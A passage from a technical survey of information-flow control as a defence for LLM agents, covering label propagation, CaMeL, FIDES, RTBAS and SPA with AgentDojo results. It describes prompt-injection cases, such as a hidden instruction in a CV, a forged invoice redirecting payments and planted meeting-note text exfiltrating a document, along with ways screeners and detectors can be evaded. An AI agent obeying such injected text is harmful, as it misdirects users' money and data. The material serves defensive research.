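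Such labels suit systems with no common authority because nobody has to rank everyone's data on one scale of secrecy. A company, its supplier and its bank can each state their own policy. The guarantee also depends on whose data is at risk, since Bob may be the attacker when the data is Alice's, and Alice may be the attacker when it is Bob's. Cecchetti and colleagues prove their theorems for every possible group of colluding principals, so one program can protect each party from the others, but their model assumes that trust relationships stay fixed while the program runs.

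### The sealed-bid auction

Cecchetti and colleagues use an auction to show what goes wrong without transparent endorsement. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer whom both trust:

| Step | Confidentiality of the bid | Integrity of the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice submits `a_bid` | Alice ∧ Bob | Alice |
| 2. The auctioneer endorses `a_bid` and broadcasts it | Alice ∧ Bob | Alice ∧ Bob |
| 3. Bob submits `b_bid` | Alice ∧ Bob | Bob |
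| 4. The auctioneer endorses `b_bid` and broadcasts it | Alice ∧ Bob | Alice ∧ Bob |
| 5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids | everyone | Alice ∧ Bob |

The label in step 2 prevents Bob from reading Alice's bid, but he can still compute with it. In step 3 he runs

```
b_bid := a_bid + 1
```

Both variables have the same confidentiality, and the result has Bob's lower integrity, so the type checker accepts the assignment. If Alice bids 70, Bob bids 71 and wins by the smallest possible margin without having seen her bid. Changing data based on a value one cannot read is called *mauling*, by analogy with attacks that turn an encrypted message into a related one without decrypting it.

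Robust declassification does not prevent the attack, because both bids are fully trusted by step 5. Transparent endorsement prevents the attack by rejecting step 4, because Bob could not have read a bid with confidentiality Alice ∧ Bob. The fix is to make the labels *less* restrictive, giving `a_bid` confidentiality Alice and `b_bid` confidentiality Bob. Each bidder can then read their own bid, so the endorsements are transparent. Bob's assignment now fails because Alice's secrets may not flow into a variable that Bob can read.

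Transparent endorsement alone is not enough either. Suppose the auctioneer uses the corrected labels but adds a preview that Bob can request before he bids:

```
if preview then a_shown := declassify(a_bid)
```

Bob sets `preview`, sees 70 and bids 71. Both endorsements are transparent because Bob can read his own bid. Robust declassification rejects the preview because Bob's untrusted request decides whether the program releases Alice's bid. If the auctioneer endorsed the request first, both rules would accept the program. The rules prevent hidden influence, but they don't determine whether an auction should have a preview.

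The combined property, *nonmalleable information flow*, has its own definition because endorsed data is supposed to influence later releases. Cecchetti and colleagues prove robust declassification only for programs without endorsement, and transparent endorsement only for programs without declassification. Their definition of the combined property compares runs in which the earlier relabelled values match. For example, if two attacks lead the program to endorse the same value, they must have the same effect on what it releases next.

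### Defining security by limiting the attacker

The definitions based on four runs have an awkward flaw. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate it with this program, where `s` is secret, `p` is public, and the untrusted variables `u1` and `u2` start at 0:

```
if s then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2
```

Someone who only watches sees 0 if `s` is true and 1 if it is false, so an active attacker can learn nothing more. But an attacker who sets `u1` to 1 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. The four-run test rejects the program because one attack distinguishes the secrets and another does not, even though the difference comes only from a badly chosen attack. The 2017 definition excludes such "inept" attacks with extra conditions. It also treats endorsements as visible events, so it rejects a version of the insecure auction that always returns 0, although nobody can influence that result.

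Kanniwadi and Myers define the same properties by asking whether a weaker attacker could always achieve the same effect. A program has a property if every attack on it has an equivalent attack within these limits:

| Property | May the weaker attacker read public data? | May it change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
| noninterference | no | no |
| robust declassification | yes | no |
| transparent endorsement | no | yes, but without mauling |
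| nonmalleable information flow | yes | yes, but without mauling |

They also prove that every attack on a well-typed program is equivalent to one by a weaker attacker that can only supply values at `endorse` statements and read results at `declassify` statements. This justifies the common practice of reviewing those statements especially closely. The proofs are termination-insensitive and have been checked with the Rocq proof assistant. They cover a sequential, deterministic language, so programs with several threads still need the methods of the earlier sections.

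### Endorsing one of a few values

These rules control when a program may endorse, but an endorsed string can still contain anything its author chose. As a further safeguard, a program can endorse only values from a fixed list. If the list has *n* values, an attacker can choose among at most *n* results, so each endorsement gives the attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of influence.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds this idea into labels, which also record each value's type. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then let an action depend on an untrusted true-or-false answer but not on untrusted text, because the answer carries only one bit.

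*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent that sorts incoming email into fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. With eight categories, the sender of an email has at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. Someone who sends 20 emails can choose among 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ sequences of categories, for up to 60 bits of influence.

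The order of the steps matters here too, because if a program tests whether an untrusted category is on the list and endorses it inside the branch, the pc is already untrusted and the endorsement has no effect. Garby and colleagues therefore endorse a copy first, test the copy, and pass it on only if it is on the list. Otherwise the program continues with the original value, which keeps its untrusted label. The list must also be fixed in the program, since an attacker who could extend it would escape the limit. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the bound to future work. Such a proof would have to account for an attacker who deliberately fails the test. If the program visibly behaves differently in that case, there are nine possible outcomes rather than eight, or slightly more than 3 bits.

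Bits also add up when a program releases secrets. If it tells a user whether a bank balance is above a chosen threshold, each answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find any whole-number balance below a million.

However, a count of bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, not how bad those outcomes are. Sixty bits of influence over email subjects may be harmless, while a single bit that decides whether to send a large payment can be very costly. The effect also depends on how the rest of the system uses the values. Nine emails, or 27 bits, can encode any eight-digit account number, which becomes dangerous if a later step decodes the sequence of categories.

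For payments, the choice of values on the list therefore matters more than their number. An invoice that can select only one of 200 registered supplier accounts has less than 8 bits of influence, and a stranger's account is not among the choices, though the attacker might still redirect money to the wrong supplier. An invoice that can supply any eight-digit number has about 27 bits, and one of those numbers may be the attacker's account.

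A new supplier's account is not in the register, so the company cannot use the register for the first payment. Garby and colleagues face the same problem with their banking agent, which has to endorse account numbers from untrusted files. They argue that the endorsement is justified because the user chose to trust the file by asking the agent to pay the bill in it. Run-time label checks can ensure that an endorsement takes effect only if the agent planned it before reading the file, but they cannot verify that the account number is genuine.

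## How labels pass through a language model

A program needs a value's label before it can endorse or declassify the value. In ordinary code, the typing rules derive the label from the expression. For example, `a + b` depends only on `a` and `b`. A call to a language model has no such expression to analyze, and any word of the model's *context*, all the text it has been shown so far, may affect any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls label propagation through models an open problem and says that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

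### The context label

The safe rule is to give every output the *context label*, which is the join of the labels of everything in the context. The basic planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* follows this rule by keeping one label for the message history and joining each new message's label to it. When the model outputs a tool call, the tool's name and all its arguments get the context label. This label also serves as the program-counter (pc) label, because it covers the model's choice of action as well as the data in the action.

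Suppose the planner in the invoice system is now a language model. An employee asks it to read a new invoice, pay the office rent to the landlord's registered account, and email the supplier to say that the invoice has arrived.

| Step | Label of the new text, or label required | Context label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| receive the request | public, trusted | public, trusted | – |
| read the invoice | public, untrusted | public, untrusted | – |
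| look up the landlord's account | secret, trusted | secret, untrusted | – |
| order the rent payment | requires trusted | secret, untrusted | **blocked** |
| email the supplier | requires public | secret, untrusted | **blocked** |

The invoice has nothing to do with the rent, but the rule treats this run the same as one in which the invoice contained an instruction to change the payment. If the planner had paid the rent first, both the lookup and the payment would have passed. Once the planner has read the invoice, every later output in the session is untrusted. *APPA* (2026), which describes another label-tracking system for agents, notes that an agent's label can only become more restrictive and, in a finite lattice, stops changing after finitely many steps. In the four-label lattice, reading one untrusted document and one secret document is enough to raise the label to the top.

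### What to label

A designer can label whole messages, fields within a message, or smaller stretches of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a model reads a stream of tokens (words or parts of words) and that nothing in the stream shows which tokens belong under one label. It suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages, or labelling web text by the site it came from.

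*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides each message into regions. It would label an email's subject and body untrusted but might label the sender's address trusted, because the address has to follow a strict format. The format limits what the address can contain, but an untrusted party may still have chosen it, so labeling it trusted amounts to an endorsement.

RTBAS treats unlabeled text as public and trusted by default, which is convenient but unsafe if a developer forgets to label a source. *APPA* instead records which sources still lack full labels and lets a check pass only if it would also pass once they have them.

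Smaller units help only if the system can leave some of them out, because otherwise the output still gets the join of all their labels.

### Dropping the labels of unused text

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of documents that influenced the output. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full context *C* to get an output *y*.
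2. Pick a less restrictive label *L* and keep only the documents whose labels may flow to *L*. Call these *C*↓*L*.
3. Measure how well the model predicts *y* from *C*↓*L*. Accept *L* if the score falls by at most a tolerance λ.
4. Run the model again on *C*↓*L* and return the new output with label *L*.

The score *U* is the negative of *perplexity*, a measure of how much a text surprises the model per token. With *n* tokens in *y*, and *p*ᵢ for the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token after the ones before it, the test in step 3 is

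```
U  =  − (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

accept L  if  U(y given C) − U(y given C↓L) ≤ λ
```

The planner's order to pay the rent is about as likely without the invoice as with it, so the method would label the order "secret, trusted" and allow the payment. An order to pay the invoice contains an amount that the model could hardly predict without reading the invoice, so that order stays untrusted. Finer tracking can unblock actions that do not depend on untrusted data, but paying an invoice does depend on it and still needs an endorsement.

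Siddiqui and colleagues search over labels instead of trying every subset of the documents, which saves much computation when there are few labels. The search abandons a branch when a label fails the test. It is guaranteed to find every minimal label only if extra documents never make the model's predictions worse. Irrelevant text sometimes distracts models, so the method may return a stricter label than necessary.

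In tests on synthetic personal records, news articles and agent conversations, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on each dataset and improved on the context label in at least 50%. In the agent conversations, its label was more permissive than the baseline's in over 85% of cases. The baseline asked the model itself to predict the label.

Step 4 makes the label credible because the returned text comes from a run without the excluded documents. But those documents still affect which label passes step 3, so a secret document can determine whether a public answer appears at all. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak. With more than two labels, an observer in the middle of the lattice can also see which of two versions arrived.

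*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, mentions the method as a compatible option but omits it for simplicity. Zhong and colleagues object to the number of extra model calls it needs, which they put at 16 to 64 per output for a lattice with four to six levels. They also point out that it labels a response but does not define how labels pass through the tool calls that follow.

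### How RTBAS judges relevance

RTBAS replaces the search with a single judgement before each action. A *screener* picks out the regions of the history that are relevant to the next step, and the system joins their labels. The system then masks every region whose label is not allowed to flow to that join, and the model chooses its tool calls based on the masked history. If the joined label is too restrictive for a tool, the system asks the user to confirm the call. The tool's response gets the join of its own label and the label of the step that requested it.

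For the rent payment, a good screener would select the employee's request and the landlord's account. The join of their labels is "secret, trusted", so the system masks the invoice and the model writes the payment order without it.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history, with numbered markers around each region, and lists the relevant regions. The other has the agent write a preliminary message, then uses a small open model to measure *attention*, the weight that the model gives to each earlier token as it processes the message. A small neural network, trained on 40 labelled test cases from AgentDojo, uses these measurements to classify each region as relevant or not. It was right 81% of the time on held-out data.

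They say that a wrong judgement cannot compromise security, because the model never sees text above the chosen label. A relevant region that the screener overlooks stays visible if its label is low enough. Otherwise it is masked, and the task may fail. This argument is mostly right, but the screener reads the untrusted text. Text in an invoice could lead it to judge the landlord's account irrelevant, and the planner would then act without the account, under a trusted label. The masked history depends on the excluded text only through the chosen label, and the four-label lattice allows at most four masked histories per step. This limits the attacker's influence, but noninterference would allow none.

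In 629 AgentDojo test cases with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. One injection fell outside the policy because it was in text the user had written, which counted as trusted. The system skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user about them. Under attack, it lost less than 1% of the undefended agent's utility with the judge model and about 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it lost 10% with the judge model and 7.4% with the screener. The losses were presumably smaller under attack because injections also interfere with the undefended agent's tasks.

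Utility was below average on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, many of which involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. It fell to 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without confirmation. In the banking tasks, the judge more than doubled the running time and the number of tokens.

A second experiment tested whether the system asks for confirmation at the right times. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping in which private data was already in the history. Their error rates correspond to these numbers of tasks:

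| Method | Asked unnecessarily | Did not ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| ask before every tool call | 11 | 0 |
| mask all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS with judge model | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with attention screener | 6 | 4 |

RTBAS asks the user for confirmation far less often than a system that always asks, but its four failures in the last column show that relevance is hard to judge even without an attacker. Masking keeps data wrongly judged irrelevant out of the tool call, so the task typically fails, for example because a flight booking lacks a card number.

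### Labels measured in bits

In all these methods, a label either applies or does not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes *soft labels*, which record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. It also suggests measuring influence by removing or changing inputs, or by analysing the model's internal workings.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, worked out a soft label in detail. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF asks how much one could learn about a small random change to these numbers, within a chosen stretch of text, by observing the next token. The quantity is *mutual information*, which is zero if the output is independent of the change. For random changes of variance τ, they bound it by

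```
flow  ≤  ½ log det( I + τM )  +  terms that shrink faster than τ

M  =  Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J          F  =  diag(p) − p pᵀ
```

Here *J* describes how the text affects the model's final internal state, *W* turns that state into a score for each possible token, and *F* describes how changes in the scores affect the probabilities *p*. The proof assistant Lean has checked the bound.

In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. By GIF's measure, 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from neutral text. GIF's bits measure sensitivity to small changes in the text, but an attacker can replace the whole text. They are therefore not comparable to the bits in the previous section, which measure how many outcomes an attacker could choose among.

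*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model choosing between two tokens with scores 20*u* and 0, where *u* is the input. At *u* = 1 the first token is almost certain, so *F* is close to zero and the measured influence is below one millionth. Yet changing *u* to −1 reverses the choice, so the input determines the output. Such confident outputs are common. Xu and colleagues found that in one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, less than 1% of the probability on average went to other tokens. GIF can therefore report almost no flow for a planner's short, certain answer to a question such as "should we pay this?"

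Štorek and colleagues report that GIF found nearly all the violations on three agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Xu and colleagues, who built a competing tool called Sightline, tested both tools on prompts from open-source programs. They measured how often a text that affected the output scored higher than one that did not, where guessing gives 50%. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the better version of GIF reached 63% to 75%, depending on the model, and Sightline reached 91% to 96%. The two sets of results are compatible because the benchmarks differ, but the second set makes GIF's near-perfect detection on AgentDojo weak evidence of how well it works on other tasks.

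Removing one text at a time to see whether the output changes can fail when the same content occurs twice, because removing either copy may change nothing. Adding two extra copies to the prompt lowered this method's score from at least 93% to between 54% and 69%. Siddiqui and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because it removes all documents above a label together.

Sightline measures how much each part of the model attends to an input while writing the output, and learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. Xu and colleagues prove that an input with no path of attention to the output has no influence under small changes. They also prove that faint attention does not rule out influence, and give a case in which changing an input with an attention weight of about two billionths can reverse the output. Sightline therefore relies on a statistical guarantee,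 setting its threshold on labelled examples so that, on average, it misses at most a chosen share of true flows.

With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. But only 12% to 14% of inputs had unnecessary labels, so it removed roughly 5% to 9% of all labels. A programmer who puts a value into a prompt usually wants the model to use it. An agent's long history probably contains more irrelevant text. Xu and colleagues report that Sightline also removed about half of the unnecessary labels in an agent, without letting any attack through.

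The 1% guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. An attacker can search for inputs that Sightline misses, and may need only one. Mistakes are also more serious than in RTBAS, because Sightline removes the label but keeps the output, so a missed input still influences an output that now has the wrong label. Soft labels in general also require someone to decide how many bits should block a payment, and many flows below that limit can add up to one above it.

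### Label creep across many agents

If labels are hard to track within a model, the work can be divided among several agents, each with its own context. Suppose the invoice system has a bookkeeper agent that needs the bank balance from the payer. The payer can send it directly, which keeps the planner's context public and lets the planner still write to suppliers. If the planner relays the message instead, its own context becomes secret and its later emails fail the check.

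In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulator that runs no language model. Each task is a random graph of tool calls in which some calls need the results of others, and each call belongs to one agent. Certain calls introduce secret data. An agent's label is the join of the labels on everything it has received or relayed, and nothing lowers it.

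Most of the experiments use the same 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each. The simulator assigns calls to agents at random, runs them in an order that respects their dependencies, and sends results along the shortest available path. Where a task has too many possible orders to try them all, it samples 10,000. The agents are connected in one of these ways:

| Layout | Connections |
|---|---|
| mesh | every agent to every other |
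| star | every agent to an extra hub that only relays |
| ring | each agent to two neighbours |
| hierarchy | agents under two managers, who report to a supervisor; these three only relay |
| five random graphs | each possible link included with probability 0.1 to 0.5, redrawn until all agents are connected |
| ideal baseline | exactly the direct links that the task needs |

*Utility loss* is the share of tool calls that introduce secret data or run in an agent whose label is already secret. *Excess loss* compares a layout with the ideal baseline for the same task:

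```
loss(task, layout)    =  secret tool calls / all tool calls
excess(task, layout)  =  loss(task, layout) − loss(task, ideal baseline)
```

With five agents and four secret calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the ideal baseline. The hub of a star calls no tools, so its own label does no direct harm, but once it has relayed one secret, everything it relays afterwards also carries a secret label. In a separate test with one secret call, the excess loss rose as tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls in every layout without direct links between all agents.

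Across the nine fixed layouts, the rank correlation between loss and *density*, the share of possible links that exist, was as strong as −0.96, meaning that sorting the layouts by density almost exactly reverses their order by loss. Loss tended to rise with average path length, with a correlation of 0.87. Both figures come from only nine graphs, and they largely follow from the simulator's rules, since labels spread unnecessarily only when agents relay messages and denser graphs need less relaying.

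Gregory and colleagues then raised the number of agents from 5 to 20, with 10 of the 20 calls secret. Loss fell in every layout because each context mixed fewer calls. The excess mostly rose in the star, ring and hierarchy, but not in the mesh or the random graphs. The mesh and random graphs have more links to monitor, however, and the study uses the number of links as its measure of security cost. Going from 5 to 20 agents increases the links from 10 to 190 in a mesh, but only from 5 to 20 in a ring.

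They suggest sparser random graphs as a compromise and note that one with link probability 0.3 should need 70% fewer links than a mesh. However, the five-agent graph they generated with that probability had a density of 0.7, which means only 30% fewer links, so its good performance is not evidence that a graph with 70% fewer links would do as well.

Grouping the secret tools in a few agents lowered the loss in every layout. In the invoice system, this would mean giving one agent all the bank access. Grouping the tools also increased the excess loss in the layouts with missing links, because the ideal baseline improved even more. Isolating the secret tools helps most when the other agents do not have to relay the tools' results.

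Utility loss in this study is a proxy for blocked work. It counts every call made with a secret label, including calls to tools that are allowed to receive secrets, so it overstates how many calls a policy would block. If 10 of 20 calls introduce secrets, the loss is at least 50% under any layout. Utility loss also doesn't measure how many tasks would fail, since one blocked call may ruin a task while ten others may not matter. Real tasks differ from the simulator's random graphs, and a real agent might find another route after a block. A sensible planner could also make its public calls first, whereas the simulator averages over orders. Gregory and colleagues leave tests on real agents to future work.

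Even the ideal baseline lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone cannot prevent label creep and that systems also need declassification. A designer can also keep the text of untrusted data out of the planner's context.

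## Planning without reading untrusted data

In the invoice example, reading an invoice made the planner's context label untrusted, so the planner could no longer pay the office rent. Willison's blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed a design in which the planner never reads untrusted text.

The design uses two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The *planner* receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, but it cannot call tools. The controller executes the calls, stores each result in a variable and passes the planner only the variable's name. When the planner uses that name in a later call, the controller fills in the contents.

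Here is the same task with a label on each variable. The employee wants the agent to read the new invoice, pay the rent and tell the supplier that the invoice has arrived.

| Step | New variable, or label required | Context label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| receive the request | – | public, trusted | – |
| read the invoice | `$invoice`: public, untrusted | public, trusted | – |
| look up the landlord's account | `$landlord`: secret, trusted | public, trusted | – |
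| order the rent payment to `$landlord` | requires trusted | public, trusted | passes |
| have the quarantined model find the supplier's email address in `$invoice` | `$address`: public, untrusted | public, trusted | – |
| email "Your invoice has arrived" to `$address` | requires public | public, trusted | passes |

The context label never rises, because the planner has read only the employee's request and some variable names. The invoice can't redirect the rent payment. A forged invoice can still determine who receives the email, but the email contains one fixed, public sentence.

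As an exception, Willison let the planner see an answer from the quarantined model if the controller had checked that it belonged to a fixed set of categories. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use. The solution also doesn't protect a user who reads a summary written under an attacker's influence and follows its advice to paste private data into a hostile website.

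### CaMeL

The 2023 design protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can plant text that makes the model return the attacker's address instead, and the agent then sends the document there.

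Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to pay the latest invoice, the program might look like this:

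```
invoice = read_latest_invoice()
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice, Number)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should receive it?", invoice, AccountNumber)
order_payment(account, amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Here `account` comes from `invoice`, which comes from an outsider, so `account` is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as an ordinary Python function. The policy for `order_payment` could require that the account number come from the user or the company's register. If it comes from anywhere else, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user to approve it.

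Policies written as code can express conditions that an ordering of labels cannot. But Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that the guarantee then depends on someone having written each tool's policy correctly, instead of on one rule for all flows. The CaMeL paper lists as limitations the work of writing and maintaining policies and the risk that users who see too many approval requests will start approving everything. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter's tracking, and the next section describes flaws that later researchers found in it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to agents that call each other, which a later section covers.

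### FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any tool runs. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets its planner choose one action at a time and read any result that would not raise the label on the planner's context.

FIDES compares the label of each field in a tool's result with the context label. If the field's label may flow to the context label, the planner sees the field. Otherwise FIDES stores it in a variable. In a list of emails, for example, the planner might see trusted dates and sender addresses, with variable names in place of the untrusted subjects and bodies.

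When the planner needs to know what a hidden value contains, it can expand the variable, which adds the text to its context and raises the context label for the rest of the session. Or it can ask the quarantined model a question and specify the type of the answer. *Constrained decoding* then restricts the tokens the model can produce so that the answer always has that type. FIDES records the type in the answer's label (see the section on endorsement).

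A user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner calls the email tool. The emails go into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request. The answer must be true or false.
3. The planner expands this answer. Its context is now untrusted, but the label shows that the untrusted part is a single true-or-false value.
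4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The last step fails under a strict policy. It passes under a policy that accepts untrusted true-or-false answers, but the sender still controls the details of the event.

FIDES checks a policy before every tool call. The label on the *choice* of call is separate from the labels on its arguments, so a trusted decision to send a message can include an untrusted message body. There are two basic policies:

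```
trusted action:    the choice of call, and every argument
                   the policy protects, must be trusted
permitted flow:    everyone who will receive the data
                   must be allowed to read it
```

The trusted-action policy stops injected text from causing a payment. The permitted-flow policy does not stop an injection, but it limits the damage by keeping secrets from people who aren't allowed to read them. A system can also accept any call that sends data and satisfies either policy. A secret may then go to someone outside its list of readers only if the planner made that decision in a trusted context, which is a form of robust declassification. This allows deliberate releases, but also mistaken ones by the planner.

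### What the FIDES guarantee covers

The formal guarantee for FIDES is a confidentiality property called *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Let *d* be the datastore, meaning everything the tools can read and write, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. The property requires:

```
for every run from d1 with combined effect g,
and every d2 that agrees with d1 on public data:
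      g(d1) and g(d2) agree on public data
```

Explicit secrecy ignores implicit flows because it applies the same series of calls to a different datastore, whereas noninterference allows the second run to make different calls. An agent that opens one of two web pages depending on the bank balance satisfies explicit secrecy, even though whoever runs the pages learns something about the balance.

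The Microsoft team that built FIDES deliberately chose explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. They argue that noninterference would in practice forbid any call with public effects after a call that may read secrets. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets, and its definition assumes that the language model is deterministic. The team states that the planning loop can enforce explicit secrecy but gives no numbered theorem with a proof.

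The definition as written also misses some leaks, because it treats the planner's memory as part of the fixed program. Suppose one call reads a password into that memory and a second call posts it publicly. Applying the same calls to a datastore with a different password posts the *first* password again, so the public results match and the definition accepts the leak. The permitted-flow policy would still block the second call, because the password keeps its label.

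Explicit secrecy does not cover integrity, so protection against injection comes from the trusted-action policy. That protection depends on correct labels and a correct list of consequential tools.

### Results on AgentDojo

The FIDES team tested several planners on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using an attack whose author knows which tools the agent has. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. Utility is the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack. The last column gives the number of successful injections, based on the team's manual review of AgentDojo's verdicts.

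| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text alone stopped most attacks, but 21 succeeded because the planner could still expand a variable and follow instructions inside it. The policy checks stopped those 21. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, utility fell from 84% for the undefended planner to 50% for FIDES with checks, 8 percentage points above the basic planner with the same checks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was better at using variables, the lead grew to 16 points.

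The zero in the last column means that no attack violated the policy. Three attacks still succeeded against FIDES with checks under AgentDojo's scoring. The team attributes these to harmless actions that the policy allowed or to scoring errors. The labels also fitted the test unusually well, because the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use. The team left constrained decoding out of these runs, so the results do not show how effective typed extraction is.

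Some successes also came from guessing. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The suspicious text was hidden in a variable, but the planner saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had entered the planner's context.

The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, claims that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests with other models were less favourable on utility. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks with five models. Utility without attacks varied from about 26% to 67% depending on the model and defence, while attack success was mostly below 2%. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% of the tasks, and half of AgentDojo's standard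 attacks succeeded against it.

### Fewer requests for approval

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to label-based systems. The tests treat every blocked call as final, while the undefended agent may take any action. Real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user for approval before most consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many tasks an agent completes without human approval, and how many approvals its successful runs need in total.

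Labels reduced the number of approvals an agent needed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average across the AgentDojo tasks. A basic planner with a context label, which asked only when a call failed the policy check, needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

PRUDENTIA adds a planner that is given the label of its context and the policy of each tool. Before the planner expands a variable, it must justify doing so and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten errands, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

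With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asks. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

These figures come from runs without attacks and assume a person would approve every call in a successful run. The security claim assumes the same person would notice and refuse anything an attacker caused. Endorsement makes the second assumption riskier, because someone who approves ten payments one by one has ten chances to notice a wrong account, while someone who endorses the email has only one. Any instruction hidden in the endorsed email also reaches the planner as trusted text. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

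### Agents that remember earlier requests

When an agent keeps results between requests, an attack hidden in those results can take effect during a later request. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the planner reads the stored invoice on Tuesday, an instruction hidden in it takes effect then.

The SPA system stores three things for each result: the value, its label, and a description that the planner wrote before the value existed. Later planners see only the description. Their plans can retrieve the value, but it keeps its original label, so an untrusted account number is still untrusted when a later plan uses it.

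SPA also checks each plan before any tool runs. The planner writes the complete plan in a small language with steps for retrieving stored results, calling tools, asking the quarantined model, displaying output, branching and looping. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, including the program-counter label (pc), much as the 1996 type system does. If any call breaks its tool's policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planner can't try again, because it could then revise an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

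Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version they made by splitting each task into several requests. They used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano.

| Test | Label checks | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo split into several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo split into several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

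In the first test, writing the plan in advance stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks. The label checks stopped the remaining four but reduced utility by almost half, mainly because many ordinary tasks use untrusted data in a trusted action. SPA also sets a single integrity requirement for all of a tool's arguments, so an untrusted message body can block a call whose recipient is trusted. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument, which FIDES already allows.

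The test with several requests provides little evidence about delayed attacks, because attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time even when the researchers turned off the label checks and let later planners read the stored values directly. The researchers acknowledge that the attack was not designed to lie dormant in an agent's memory.

### When untrusted text decides the next step

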